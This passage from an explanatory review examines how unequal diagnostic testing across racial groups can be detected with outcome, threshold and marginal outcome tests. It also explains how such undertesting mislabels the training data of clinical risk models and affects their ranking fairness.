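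After the new policy, the share of patients who tested positive for cannabis alone fell from 9.5% to 0.8% among Black patients and from 2.4% to 0.1% among White patients. Cannabis use is unlikely to have fallen so quickly, so most of the drop must come from tests that clinicians no longer ordered. Positive results for other nonprescribed drugs changed little, from 2.5% to 2.0% of deliveries, which suggests that the discontinued tests had detected little except cannabis. A dataset that spans the policy change in October 2022 would therefore show a steep decline in cannabis use among Black mothers that probably did not occur.

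### Patients and countries with little data

Indigenous patients are nearly absent from this research. Marin and colleagues pooled American Indian and Native Hawaiian children with Asian children, multiracial children and those of unknown race, and reported a single imaging rate of 26.7%. They cited small numbers and the variety within the group. But American Indian children made 0.2% of the visits, or about 26,000, and Asian children made about 327,000, which is enough to estimate at least a raw rate for each group. Small numbers were a real obstacle in Pennsylvania, where Jarlenski and colleagues reported too few American Indian and Alaska Native patients to analyze.

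*Implementing Best Practice When Screening Birthing People for a Substance Use Disorder* describes a 2022 review of about 6,000 patients' charts. Most of the patients whom staff tested for drugs were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, but White patients tested positive more often. The first finding alone does not show a difference in testing rates, because Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients may also have made up most of the patients.

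The way a hospital records ethnicity can also make a comparison impossible. The widely used MIMIC-IV dataset comes from a Boston hospital that listed "Hispanic/Latino" as a race. Chang and colleagues therefore could not tell which of the patients recorded as Hispanic were Black or White, and left them out of their matched comparison for that dataset.

Other datasets have no ethnicity field. *Analysis of the kidney failure risk equation implementation in routine clinical practice* (2025) found that only 44.5% of people with chronic kidney disease in one region had a urine albumin test. Women, younger adults and people in the poorest areas were less likely to have one, but the researchers could not check for ethnic gaps because they had no data on ethnicity. The British work on dementia is the main exception to this shortage outside the United States, but the reviewers describe the pattern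 across ethnic groups there as "complex, not fully clear".

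## Separating medical need from access, practice and bias

Clinicians may test one group less often because its members are less ill, because they use hospitals that test less, because they decline tests, or because clinicians require stronger signs of illness before testing them. A gap in testing rates between matched patients could fit any of these explanations, since auditors can match patients only on what the record contains. The cause matters to model builders because missed tests make labels wrong only when the untested patients were sick.

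Researchers who study discrimination in lending and policing face the same difficulty, and most of the methods below come from their work. Each method combines the testing rate with data on test results or on what later happened to untested patients.

### Comparing yield between groups

Yield is the share of tests that find the disease. Suppose doctors test White patients on slight suspicion but Black patients only when they look very ill. Tests of Black patients will then find disease more often, so a higher yield suggests a stricter standard. The economist Gary Becker proposed this reasoning, known as the outcome test, for lending. If minority borrowers repay more often than White borrowers, the bank may be approving only exceptionally safe minority applicants. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) ranks the outcome test among the most popular ways of detecting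 discrimination. The method is appealing because an auditor does not need to know how ill the untested patients were.

Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, applied a version of this idea to 3.68 million hospital encounters in Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and North Carolina from 2016 to 2018. They inferred negative test results from the final diagnosis. US coding rules let a hospital list a symptom such as "abdominal pain" as the main diagnosis only if clinicians found nothing more specific, so a patient who had an abdominal CT scan and left with that diagnosis probably had a negative scan. The tests they used were an abdominal CT scan or an endoscopy for abdominal pain and for nausea or vomiting; a chest CT scan or a stress test for chest pain; and a brain CT scan or a stress test for fainting.

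Among patients sent home from the emergency department with one of these diagnoses, Black patients had 0.74 times the odds of a paired test that White patients had (confidence interval 0.72 to 0.75). At that ratio, if clinicians tested a third of the White patients, they would test about 27% of the Black patients. The odds ratio was 0.92 for patients kept for observation and 1.00 for inpatients. Hispanic patients sent home from the emergency department had the same odds as White patients.

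The researchers offer two explanations and suspect that both are true. White patients may have more unnecessary tests, since more of them had a test that led to no specific diagnosis. Black patients may have too few tests and more missed diagnoses. The study did not follow patients after they left, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Only missed diagnoses would put errors in a model's training labels.

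Selecting patients by their diagnosis on leaving can also distort the comparison. A patient whose scan finds appendicitis leaves with that diagnosis and drops out, so a group whose scans find disease more often will appear less tested. Suppose doctors scan 400 of 1,000 patients with abdominal pain in each of two groups, and the scans find disease in 10% of those scanned in the first group and 30% in the second. Among those who leave with "abdominal pain", 360 of 960 patients in the first group had a scan, compared with 280 of 880 in the second. The odds ratio for the second group relative to the first is 0.78, although doctors scanned both groups equally often. This is an unlikely explanation for the result Ellenbogen and colleagues found. In an additional analysis, they selected patients by their complaint on arrival, which a test cannot change, and the gap for Black patients sent home was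 about the same size.

### How average yield can mislead

Yield is an average over all tested patients, whereas clinicians' testing threshold is visible only in the patients they barely decided to test. In the example below, each group consists of two equally large sets of patients, which clinicians can tell apart. Clinicians test everyone whose risk is above the threshold.

| Group | Risk of disease | Testing threshold | Share tested | Yield |
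|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half at 2%, half at 20% | 5% | 50% | 20% |
| B | Half at 8%, half at 12% | 5% | 100% | 10% |
| C | Half at 8%, half at 20% | 15% | 50% | 20% |

Doctors apply the same 5% testing threshold to groups A and B, but group A gets half as many tests as group B, with twice the yield. An auditor looking at either number would wrongly conclude that doctors undertest group A. Doctors apply a 15% threshold to group C, but its testing rate and yield are the same as group A's. The auditor would find nothing wrong, although doctors leave 40 sick patients per 1,000 untested in group C and 10 per 1,000 in group A.

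A single threshold does not guarantee equally complete labels either. Per 1,000 patients, 10 of group A's 110 cases are missing from the records, while none of group B's are.

Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. In Raleigh, North Carolina, for example, police searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the White drivers. They found drugs, weapons or other contraband on 16% of the Black drivers they searched and 13% of the White drivers. By the outcome test, officers were biased against White drivers. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) estimated that the bias was against Black drivers, whom officers searched once the chance of contraband passed about 6%, compared with about 9% for White drivers. More of the Black drivers were very likely to have contraband, possibly because it was more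 often in plain view, and those drivers raised the share of searches of Black drivers that found contraband.

### Estimating the threshold

Simoiu and colleagues call their method a threshold test. It estimates each group's threshold along with the spread of risk within the group. Applied to medicine, it assumes that a doctor forms an estimate p of each patient's risk and orders a test if p exceeds a threshold z. For one group at one hospital, the two numbers that an auditor can observe are then:

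share tested = P(p > z)

yield = E[p | p > z]

The second line is the average risk among patients above the threshold. These two numbers cannot determine the threshold, because the model has three unknowns: the group's average risk, how widely risk varies within the group, and z. Simoiu and colleagues show this with two invented scenarios that have identical search and success rates, but a different group faces the lower threshold in each.

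They solve this by combining data from many places. They assume that each group's pattern of risk is the sum, on a suitable scale, of a group effect that is the same everywhere and a local effect that is the same for every group. Thresholds can differ freely. With four racial groups and 100 police departments, the model has 606 unknowns and 800 observations. With only two groups, however, unknowns always outnumber observations by two, no matter how many places the analyst adds. An auditor who compares only Black and White patients must therefore rely more on the model's prior assumptions.

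*Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (Pierson, 2020) adapted the method to medicine. In every state with data, COVID-19 tests came back positive more often for Black people than for White people, which commentators took as a sign that Black people were undertested. But infection was also more common among Black people, so their tests could have come back positive more often even if the threshold for testing was the same for both groups. Pierson fitted the model to test and case counts from Indiana counties up to August 16, 2020.

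The estimated thresholds averaged 10% for Hispanic residents, 4% for Black residents and 3% for White residents. The threshold was 3.6 times as high for Hispanic residents as for White residents, and 1.4 times as high for Black residents. Both minority groups also had a higher risk of infection, so part of the difference in positive results reflected real need. In five counties, the yield comparison gave the opposite result for Black residents, whose tests were positive less often than White residents' tests.

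The three groups ranked in the same order under all six combinations of model and data processing that Pierson tried, but the ratios varied, from 1.4 to 1.8 for Black residents and from about 3.6 to 4.4 for Hispanic residents. One reason is that only about half of the tests and cases in the median county had a recorded ethnicity.

A high threshold may also reflect patients' decisions rather than doctors', because in 2020 many people decided for themselves whether to seek a test. Long distances to a testing site, fear of missing work and a doctor's reluctance to test would all raise the estimated threshold in the same way, so the estimate alone cannot be used to tell them apart. Routine screening of healthy employees would lower the threshold in groups whose jobs required screening.

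In a hospital, the method's main weakness is that it assumes one threshold per group and place. Simoiu and colleagues found that random variation in thresholds did little harm, but variation linked to race can look like discrimination. For example, if police search drivers more readily at night and also stop more Black drivers then, Black drivers will appear to face a lower threshold. The law gives police few reasons to vary their threshold, but doctors have many good ones, such as the danger of a test to a frail patient or the lack of a treatment for what it might find. The method is also hard to use, and *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) describes the statistical knowledge it requires as an obstacle to adoption.

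### Comparing patients at the margin

A marginal outcome test compares only the patients about whom a doctor was undecided, which avoids the need to model how risk is distributed. Researchers find these patients by using nearly random variation in how often doctors test, such as the assignment of patients to doctors with different testing habits. The marginal patients are the additional ones whom high-testing doctors test.

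Suppose chance sends similar patients to two sets of doctors, with these results per 1,000 patients of each race:

| | Low-testing doctors | High-testing doctors | Yield of the extra 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 400 tests, 40 positive | 500 tests, 45 positive | 5% |
| Black patients | 400 tests, 40 positive | 500 tests, 52 positive | 12% |

Average yield hardly differs between the races. It is 10% for both among the low-testing doctors, and 9% and 10.4% among the high-testing doctors. But the extra tests find disease more than twice as often in Black patients, which means that doctors wait for a higher risk before testing them. The test statistic is the difference between the marginal yields:

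β = P(y = 1 | marginal, a = 0) − P(y = 1 | marginal, a = 1)

With White patients as group 0, β is −7 percentage points here. A single accurate standard would make it zero.

Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, shows that a nonzero β rules out a decision-maker who ranks people by an accurate prediction of the outcome and applies one cutoff to everyone. It does not distinguish prejudice from mistaken beliefs. A doctor who judges Black patients' risk accurately but requires a higher risk before testing them can make exactly the same decisions as a doctor who underestimates their risk.

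More variation in testing rates can help distinguish these explanations. A doctor who ranks patients accurately tests those at highest risk first, so as testing expands, the additional tests should find disease less often. If they don't, the doctor is either ranking patients inaccurately or ranking them for some purpose other than finding the disease.

Some economists object that the marginal outcome test reveals little unless the cutoff depends only on race. Suppose doctors want stronger evidence before sending a frail patient for a risky procedure, and one group has more frail patients. That group's marginal patients will be at higher risk even if doctors ignore race. Hull replies that this objection uses a definition of bias under which researchers must specify everything the decision-maker knew, which they can rarely do. He instead defines bias as any departure from a single accurate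 cutoff. The test remains valid under his definition, but an auditor who finds unequal marginal yields still has to ask whether the doctors had a good reason.

Equal marginal yields do not prove fairness either. Hull describes an analysis of Texas traffic stops in which troopers searched minority drivers more often but chose whom to search almost at random, and the marginal outcome test found no bias. If doctors picked patients at random within each group but tested 60% of White patients and 40% of equally sick Black patients, marginal yields would be equal, yet the records would miss 40% of White patients' disease and 60% of Black patients'. Those shares of missed disease matter most to someone building a model from the records.

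The comparison across doctors also assumes that they would rank the same patients in the same order and differ only in how many they test. This assumption fails when doctors differ in skill, because a high-testing doctor may then be testing different patients, not just more of them.

### Using shifts to find patients left untested

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model to predict emergency patients' risk of heart attack and compared its predictions with doctors' testing decisions. Doctors had tested many patients with low predicted risk, who did not benefit. They had also left patients with high predicted risk untested, some of whom later had serious cardiac problems or died.

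Those later problems do not prove that the doctors were wrong. A doctor may skip a test because the patient is too frail for the treatment that would follow, and frail patients die more often. The researchers therefore compared emergency department shifts. Doctors test more patients on some shifts than on others, and the shift a patient arrives on has little to do with how ill she is. High-risk patients did better on shifts with more testing, which would not be expected if doctors had good reasons for leaving them untested. Low-risk patients did not benefit from the additional testing.

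To study racial disparities, an auditor would run this comparison within each group. If additional testing helps high-risk Black patients more than equally high-risk White patients, doctors are probably failing to test a larger number of Black patients who need it. The comparison requires a lot of data, because high-risk untested patients are uncommon and the auditor must divide them by group and by shift. The shifts must also be alike in other respects, because a shift that tests more because it has more staff may also treat patients better.

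### Hospitals, insurance and triage

Most of the gap in adults' emergency testing seems to arise within hospitals rather than from differences between them. Ellenbogen and colleagues compared Black and White patients within the same hospital, and the gap was only slightly larger when they compared patients regardless of hospital. The size of the gap still depends on the hospital, since imaging gaps were wider at children's hospitals with more minority patients.

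Insurance is also a weak explanation. Adjusting for insurance and neighborhood income raised the odds ratio for Black patients sent home from the emergency department only from 0.71 to 0.74. Among Medicaid patients it was 0.72, and the results were similar for patients who paid for themselves and at every level of neighborhood income. US law requires emergency departments to examine and stabilize patients who cannot pay. However, the average income of a zip code is a crude measure of a patient's means, and Ellenbogen and colleagues note that wealthier or better-educated patients may want more tests.

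The gap was much smaller among patients aged 65 or over, all of whom had Medicare in this analysis. Their odds ratio was 0.93, compared with 0.72 for younger patients. The gap was undiminished among younger patients who all had Medicaid, which is evidence against universal coverage as the reason for the difference. Doctors may use less discretion with older patients, whose symptoms more often turn out to be serious.

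The evidence on triage is stronger. In several other studies cited by Ellenbogen and colleagues, as in the St. Paul study, nurses rated Black patients as less urgent than similar White patients. Even when their scores are urgent, Black patients may be more likely than White patients to be sent to a fast-track area for simpler cases. A less urgent score can affect which clinician sees the patient, where and how soon. Long waits can also prevent testing, because some patients leave before they are tested.

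It is less clear how much of the testing gap triage causes. The four-state data contained no triage scores, and biased scoring did not explain the gaps in blood testing between matched patients in Boston and Michigan.

The absence of a gap among inpatients could have more than one explanation. Ellenbogen and colleagues suggest that emergency doctors make more quick decisions under time pressure, which leaves more room for stereotypes. But hospitals kept 17.6% of the Black patients in the study for observation or admission, compared with 20.9% of the White patients. If doctors admit Black patients only when they are sicker, those patients need more tests, and equal testing rates among inpatients could hide a stricter standard for testing Black patients.

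### Clinicians' judgment

The most direct way to isolate clinicians' judgment is to show them patients who differ only in race. Schulman, Berlin and colleagues did this in *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (1999) with 720 primary care physicians at two professional meetings. Each physician watched a recorded interview with a patient who had chest pain. Eight actors played the patients, one for each combination of race (Black or White), sex and age (55 or 70). They wore identical gowns and used the same scripts and gestures, and patients of the same age had the same insurance. The researchers also varied the type of pain, the risk factors and the result of a stress test, and randomly assigned each physician to one of the 144 resulting versions.

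The physicians estimated the chance of heart disease, then decided whether to refer the patient for cardiac catheterization, in which doctors thread a tube to the heart to look for blocked arteries. They referred 90.6% of White patients and 84.7% of Black patients. The rates for men and women were also 90.6% and 84.7%. Both gaps correspond to an odds ratio of 0.6.

Newspapers misread the odds ratio and reported that doctors were 40% less likely to refer these patients. The chance of referral was actually about 7% lower (84.7% divided by 90.6% is 0.93). Odds ratios exaggerate differences when an event is common. The odds of referral are 9.6 to 1 when 90.6% of patients are referred and 5.5 to 1 when 84.7% are, which is about 40% lower.

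The headline also didn't show that only Black women had lower odds of referral than White men. Their odds ratio was 0.4, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 0.7, while Black men and White women both had an odds ratio of 1.0. The published averages work out to a referral rate of about 79% for Black women and 91% for everyone else. According to California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*, a news summary from July 1999, the researchers conceded in the same journal that odds ratios had probably caused confusion. The journal's editors accepted responsibility for the media's overinterpretation and wrote that the evidence of racism and sexism in the study "was overstated".

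The corrected result, a gap of 12 percentage points for Black women, cannot come from differences in hospitals, insurance, symptoms or patients' refusals, because the experiment held all of these constant. Physicians' estimates of the chance of heart disease also did not differ significantly between Black and White patients, either before or after the physicians saw the stress test results, so the gap looks more like the result of a stricter threshold than of mistaken estimates of risk.

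But only two actresses played all the Black women, so physicians may have reacted to something about those two people. The result held after the researchers adjusted for how physicians perceived each patient's personality, but this adjustment cannot fully rule out that explanation. The evidence that the effect of race differed between men and women was also borderline (p = 0.06). Earlier in the same experiment, physicians recommended a stress test slightly more often for Black patients (97.8%) than for White patients (93.3%). A doctor can therefore be more willing to order a first test for a group but less willing to order the invasive test that follows.

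*Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) uses data from 1.37 million visits to Florida emergency departments in 2016 by adults with symptoms that can indicate a stroke. When doctors miss a stroke, the patient usually gets worse and soon returns to a hospital. The researchers could therefore use later visits to work out who had been having a stroke at the first visit, including patients who had not been scanned.

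Doctors missed 28% of strokes in Black patients and 16% in other patients. Black patients with a stroke were 11.5 percentage points less likely to have the brain imaging that the stroke protocol requires. Among patients who had the imaging, the rate of missed strokes did not differ significantly by race. More than 90% of the gap in missed strokes came from the gap in imaging.

To separate doctors' conduct from medical need, Philip and Ozkaya trained a model to predict stroke from the information available at the visit and compared patients with similar predicted risk. They included race as an input so the predictions would reflect any real racial difference in risk or symptoms. Among patients in the same tenth of predicted risk, Black patients were tested 24% less often. They attribute about 65% of the overall testing gap to disparate treatment, meaning differences in doctors' decisions that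 are not medically justified.

They then divided disparate treatment into two parts. Doctors used higher thresholds for Black patients, and their estimates of Black patients' risk were also less accurate, with a 19% wider spread around the model's predictions. Giving both groups the same thresholds would close about half of the gap in missed strokes. Better risk estimates would help doctors who misjudge Black patients' risk, but would do little to change the decisions of doctors who judge it correctly and still apply a higher threshold.

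This is the strongest evidence that clinicians' decisions cause some testing gaps, though the 65% is less certain than the gap in missed strokes. Patients in the same tenth of predicted risk can still differ in actual risk, particularly in the top tenth. The model also worked from billing codes and past visits, while doctors could see patients' faces and hear them speak. The study counts anyone who had a missed stroke and never returned to a Florida hospital as not having had one. If Black patients were less likely to return, the true gap in missed strokes is larger than the study found.

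### Flags, refusal and mistrust

Hospitals can attach behavioral flags to a patient's record to warn staff about past aggression or disruption. If staff flag Black patients more readily, and clinicians then keep their distance or cut visits short, flags could reduce testing. But flags would have to be common to explain a large gap. Suppose 1% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients have a flag, and clinicians test 30% of flagged patients and 60% of the rest. Flags would then lower the overall testing rate by 0.3 percentage points for Black patients and 0.15 for White patients. That 0.15-point gap is less than a tenth of the matched gap in blood count testing in Boston, though flags could still matter a great deal to the patients who have them.

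Patients' refusals are harder to rule out, because a record of completed tests does not distinguish tests that patients declined from tests that nobody offered. Refusals also distort the more sophisticated methods. If Black patients decline brain scans more often at the same level of risk, a model that uses only completed scans will estimate that doctors use a higher threshold for them. Some of what Philip and Ozkaya call racial prejudice could therefore be refusals, although few people with stroke symptoms are likely to refuse a scan that takes about 20 minutes. Refusals cannot explain any of the gap in the Schulman experiment, which measured only what physicians recommended.

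Mistrust can reduce testing even when no patient refuses a test. A patient who expects to be dismissed may describe fewer symptoms, and Ellenbogen and colleagues suggest that poor communication between Black patients and mostly White physicians leads doctors to dismiss symptoms more often. This makes need harder to separate from bias, because the doctor has weaker evidence of illness. Philip and Ozkaya treat such differences in information as a separate cause, and their figure for disparate treatment is meant to exclude them.

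An auditor can measure refusals by comparing orders with completed tests. Whether refusals affect a model depends on how its label is defined. A sepsis definition that counts culture orders is unaffected if the patient later declines the blood draw, while a label that requires a result misses the case whether the doctor didn't order the test or the patient declined it.

### Real differences in need and excess testing

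Some gaps in testing are medically justified, and this seems to be true of most of the raw gap in blood counts ordered in Boston. Minority patients can also have the greater need for a test, as with kidney disease and COVID-19, and equal testing rates then mean they are undertested.

White patients may also be tested more than they need. Ellenbogen and colleagues cite surveys in which emergency physicians acknowledged ordering too many CT scans, and a study in which White trauma patients were more likely than Black trauma patients to have a duplicate scan. They also cite a systematic review of 59 studies that measured 74 kinds of unnecessary care. White patients received more of it in 43% of the comparisons, minority patients received more in 12%, and there was no difference in 45%.

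Later studies of older Medicare patients complicate that pattern. In one, Black patients received five of 11 low-value services more often than White patients did. In another, they had more low-value tests for acute problems but less low-value screening and treatment. White patients therefore don't receive more of every low-value test, so an auditor has to examine the particular test that produces the label.

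Excess testing alone cannot explain missed disease. Ellenbogen and colleagues cite studies in which emergency departments missed appendicitis and heart attacks more often in Black patients than in White patients, consistent with the missed strokes in Florida. Cutting unnecessary tests for White patients would narrow the testing gap without finding any of these cases.

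## When unequal testing leads to unequal model errors

Undertesting puts more wrong labels in one group's records than in another's, but a model trained on those records is not always less accurate for the undertested group. In 2022, Chang and colleagues worked out some of the conditions that determine whether it is. They judged models by how well the models rank patients by risk, because hospitals that cannot treat everyone often use risk scores to choose the patients at highest risk.

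### Ranking within and between groups

The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A within-group AUC takes both patients from the same group. A cross-group AUC (xAUC), which Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced, takes the sick patient from one group and the healthy patient from the other:

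AUCₐ = P(score of a sick patient in group a > score of a healthy patient in group a)

xAUC₀,₁ = P(score of a sick patient in group 0 > score of a healthy patient in group 1)

Chang and colleagues measured two gaps, which are both zero if the model ranks the groups equally well:

ΔAUC = |AUC₁ − AUC₀|

ΔxAUC = |xAUC₀,₁ − xAUC₁,₀|

A model can rank patients equally well within each group but still make uneven errors when it ranks patients from different groups against each other. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on data from the Framingham heart study to predict coronary disease over ten years. Its AUC was 0.768 among both men and women. But it ranked men who developed the disease above women who did not 79.5% of the time, and women who developed it above men who did not 73.7% of the time. If a clinic offered preventive care to the highest scorers, women who needed it would lose places to healthy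 men more often than men who needed it would lose places to healthy women.

A gap in scores between groups does not prove that the labels are wrong. If men really are at higher risk, a model trained on perfect labels will also tend to give them higher scores.

### Three ways in which groups can differ

Chang and colleagues analyzed three settings, defined by whether groups differ in their features (x) and in their risk of disease (y) given those features.

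| | Features, P(x) | Risk given features, P(y \| x) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | Same | Same | Patients split into two groups at random |
| Setting 2 | Different | Same | One group is older |
| Setting 3 | Same | Different | Heart attacks cause different symptoms in women and men |

In Setting 1, even severe undertesting causes no gap between groups. The features carry no information about a patient's group, so a model that uses only the features may rate patients as healthier than they are, but it does so equally in both groups. Racial groups in real hospitals rarely fit this setting, because they usually differ in age, past illness or access to care.

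### Undertesting the higher-risk group

For Setting 2, Chang and colleagues assume that a score s(x) measures how ill each patient is. A patient is sick if s(x) is above a cutoff b. Clinicians test everyone in group a whose score is above a testing threshold τₐ, and they also test a small random share, c, of everyone else. Scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, and group 1 has the higher average. The theorem then states:

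if τ₁ ≤ τ₀, then ΔAUC → 0 and ΔxAUC → 0 as the training data grow

There is no ranking gap if clinicians apply the same threshold to both groups, if they undertest the lower-risk group, or if the untested patients were all healthy. The theorem also limits τ₁, but Chang and colleagues describe the permitted range as broad.

The proof relies on a result from *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), which showed that, for a broad class of labeling errors, a model that learns to rank well on the wrong labels also learns to rank well on the true ones. The main requirement here is that the chance of missing a sick patient never rises with the patient's score, so that sicker patients are still labeled positive more often.

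Undertesting the higher-risk group can violate that requirement. Suppose the higher-risk group makes up half of the patients whose true risk is 10% and 90% of those whose true risk is 20%. Suppose also that clinicians test only 20% of the higher-risk group but everyone in the other group.

| True risk | Share of patients from the higher-risk group | Recorded rate if clinicians undertest the lower-risk group | Recorded rate if clinicians undertest the higher-risk group |
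|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 90% | 18.4% | 5.6% |

When clinicians undertest the lower-risk group, the recorded rates are too low but in the right order, but when they undertest the higher-risk group, patients at 20% risk have a lower recorded rate than patients at 10% risk. A model that learned those rates would rank the patients at 20% risk below those at 10%, and nine in ten of the patients at 20% risk belong to the higher-risk group.

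### A testing rule that fits one group badly

In Setting 3, the same features mean different things in different groups. Chang and colleagues assume that each group has its own set of weights, wₐ, for how much each feature contributes to disease. Clinicians have weights too, vₐ, for how much each feature contributes to their decision to test:

sick if wₐ·x + bₐ > 0

tested if vₐ·x + βₐ > 0, or by chance

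Their second theorem covers a model that uses both the features and the group. Its ranking gaps shrink to zero as the data grow if, within each group, vₐ = δwₐ for some positive δ. Clinicians then weigh the features in proportion to their effect on disease risk, so the boundary between tested and untested patients is parallel to the boundary between sick and healthy ones. Clinicians can still require stronger signs of illness before testing one group. They then miss more of that group's cases, but the missed cases have the lowest scores, so the ranking of patients stays the same.

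In an invented example, suppose a man's heart attack risk score is twice his chest pain plus his breathlessness, while a woman's is her chest pain plus twice her breathlessness. Doctors use the men's formula for everyone and test patients who score above 4. A woman with chest pain of 3 and no breathlessness scores 6 and gets a test, although her true score is 3. A woman with breathlessness of 3 and no chest pain scores 3 and goes home untested, although her true score is 6. The second woman is labeled healthy despite her higher risk, and a model trained on many such cases would learn to rank women in the wrong order.

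### The simulation

Chang and colleagues checked the theorems on simulated patients, whose true disease status they knew. Each patient's score was the sum of ten features between 0 and 1, and everyone scoring above 5 was sick. For Setting 2, the average feature was 0.55 in the high-risk group and 0.35 in the low-risk group. Simulated clinicians tested every patient scoring above their group's testing threshold and 5% of the rest. A threshold of 5 therefore catches every sick patient, while a threshold of 7 misses most of those scoring between 5 and 7.

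The researchers kept one group's threshold at 5 and raised the other's from 5 to 7. At each step, they trained models on 2,000 patients, tested them against the true labels of 20,000 others, and repeated this 100 times. Below, "wrong labels" means the share of the undertested group's patients who were sick but labeled healthy.

| Threshold for the undertested group | High-risk group undertested: wrong labels | ΔAUC | ΔxAUC | Low-risk group undertested: wrong labels | ΔAUC | ΔxAUC |
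|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0% | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0% | 0.007 | 0.039 |
| 5.8 | 14.5% | 0.008 | 0.045 | 16.2% | 0.008 | 0.044 |
| 6.2 | 37.7% | 0.014 | 0.075 | 23.6% | 0.009 | 0.053 |
| 6.6 | 46.2% | 0.018 | 0.092 | 24.6% | 0.010 | 0.054 |
| 7.0 | 68.3% | 0.050 | 0.166 | 26.1% | 0.010 | 0.057 |

The gaps grew when clinicians undertested the high-risk group. When they undertested the low-risk group, ΔAUC never exceeded 0.01, even though they missed nearly all of that group's disease. The small gaps in the top row come from training on a limited number of patients, not from undertesting, since those labels are all correct.

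Much of the difference between the two directions comes from the number of missed cases. The low-risk group has few sick patients to miss, so its share of wrong labels levels off at about a quarter. At a threshold of 5.8, the two groups had similar shares of wrong labels and almost identical gaps. An auditor should therefore try to estimate how many cases are missing, as well as which group has fewer tests.

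The model ranked patients less accurately in the low-risk group, whose sick patients had all been tested, than in the undertested high-risk group. With a threshold of 7 for the high-risk group, the AUC was 0.850 within the low-risk group and 0.900 within the high-risk group. This is probably because most sick patients in the low-risk group had scores between 5 and 7, where the high-risk group's wrong labels were concentrated. The model's only inputs were features, so it applied what it learned from the high-risk group's missing tests to the low-risk group.

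Gaps also depend on how much the groups' average features differ. With thresholds of 5 and 6.6, a model trained on the flawed labels did as well as one trained on true labels when the averages were the same. When the averages differed by 0.3, ΔAUC was 0.03 and ΔxAUC was 0.14.

In Setting 3, Chang and colleagues rotated the boundary between sick and healthy patients in group 1, changing which combinations of features indicate disease. With four of the ten features rotated and a testing threshold of 7, ΔAUC rose from 0.143 with no rotation to 0.266 at 180 degrees.

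The starting figure of 0.143 shows that the theorems' predictions may not hold when data are limited. With no rotation, the testing rule is parallel to true risk, so the second theorem predicts no gap, but only as data become unlimited. Given enough patients, even a 5% chance of a test produces some positive labels for every kind of sick patient, and healthy patients never have any. With 2,000 patients, there were too few positive labels to learn from. Developers who work with a rare disease or a small minority group are likely to have the same problem.

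### A checklist for real data

Chang and colleagues turned their results into a decision tree. As a checklist, it has four questions:

1. **Do the groups' features differ?** Standard statistical tests can compare the groups one feature at a time. The answer is nearly always yes, if only because the groups differ in age.
2. **If so, do clinicians undertest the higher-risk group and miss sick patients?** The threshold test can help to answer this, with the weaknesses described earlier.
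3. **Do the same features carry a different risk in each group?** Recorded diagnoses cannot settle this, because undertesting distorts them. Auditors have to rely mainly on medical knowledge.
4. **If so, do clinicians weigh the features differently from the disease?** This also takes medical knowledge, since the auditor needs to know both the true pattern of risk and the pattern of testing.

A ranking gap can arise if the answers to questions 1 and 2 are both yes, or if the answers to questions 3 and 4 are both yes. Pierson's study of COVID-19 testing in Indiana is an example of the first combination, because Black and Hispanic residents had a higher infection risk and faced higher estimated testing thresholds.

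Question 2 can be hard to answer even when the testing gap is well measured. Black patients in Boston had fewer blood cultures than matched White patients, but White emergency patients were older overall, and age raises the risk of sepsis. Black patients could therefore be the lower-risk group among emergency visitors, in which case the theorem predicts little or no ranking gap. Checking this would require a measure of sepsis that doesn't depend on blood cultures.

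The checklist is more useful for raising concerns than for ruling them out. It assumes perfect separation, which means that the features determine exactly who is sick, and this is not true of any real emergency department. The theorems also assume that clinicians decide whom to test using only the features, the group and chance, but Schubert and colleagues stress that real doctors use information the model doesn't have. The numerical results come from simulated patients.

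### Equal ranking with unequal decisions

AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk, so it doesn't change when predictions are uniformly too low. Clinicians often act on the prediction itself, for example by ordering a test when the predicted risk is above 5%.

In the earlier example of two groups of 10,000 patients, 10% of each group were truly sick, but testing identified only 6.0% of group 0 and 4.5% of group 1 as sick. If the threshold for action were 5%, a model that assigned every patient their group's recorded rate would trigger action for everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1.

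Real models also distinguish between patients within a group. Suppose each group has the mix of patients below, and at every level of risk clinicians find 60% of the cases in group 0 and 45% of those in group 1.

| True risk | Patients in each group | Sick patients in each group | Prediction in group 0 | Prediction in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,500 | 100 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 500 | 6.0% | 4.5% |
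| 16% | 2,500 | 400 | 9.6% | 7.2% |

At a 5% action threshold, clinicians would act on 900 of the 1,000 sick patients in group 0 and 400 of the 1,000 in group 1. Yet the AUC is 0.625 in both groups, because the model puts each group's patients in the right order.

Cross-group AUC reveals the problem here. The model ranks a sick patient in group 0 above a healthy patient in group 1 with probability 0.81, but ranks a sick patient in group 1 above a healthy patient in group 0 with probability only 0.44. Sicker patients are never less likely to be tested in this example, but the second theorem does not rule out this result because it applies only under perfect separation. Even cross-group AUC would miss an error that lowered everyone's predictions by the same proportion.

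Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, measured how wrong labels affect the choice of an action threshold. They trained models to tell dense from non-dense breast tissue in about 192,000 mammograms and treated the scanner's manufacturer as the patient's group. For one manufacturer at a time, they relabeled 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as non-dense. They then set the threshold so that the model would classify 10% of non-dense images in a separate validation set as dense.

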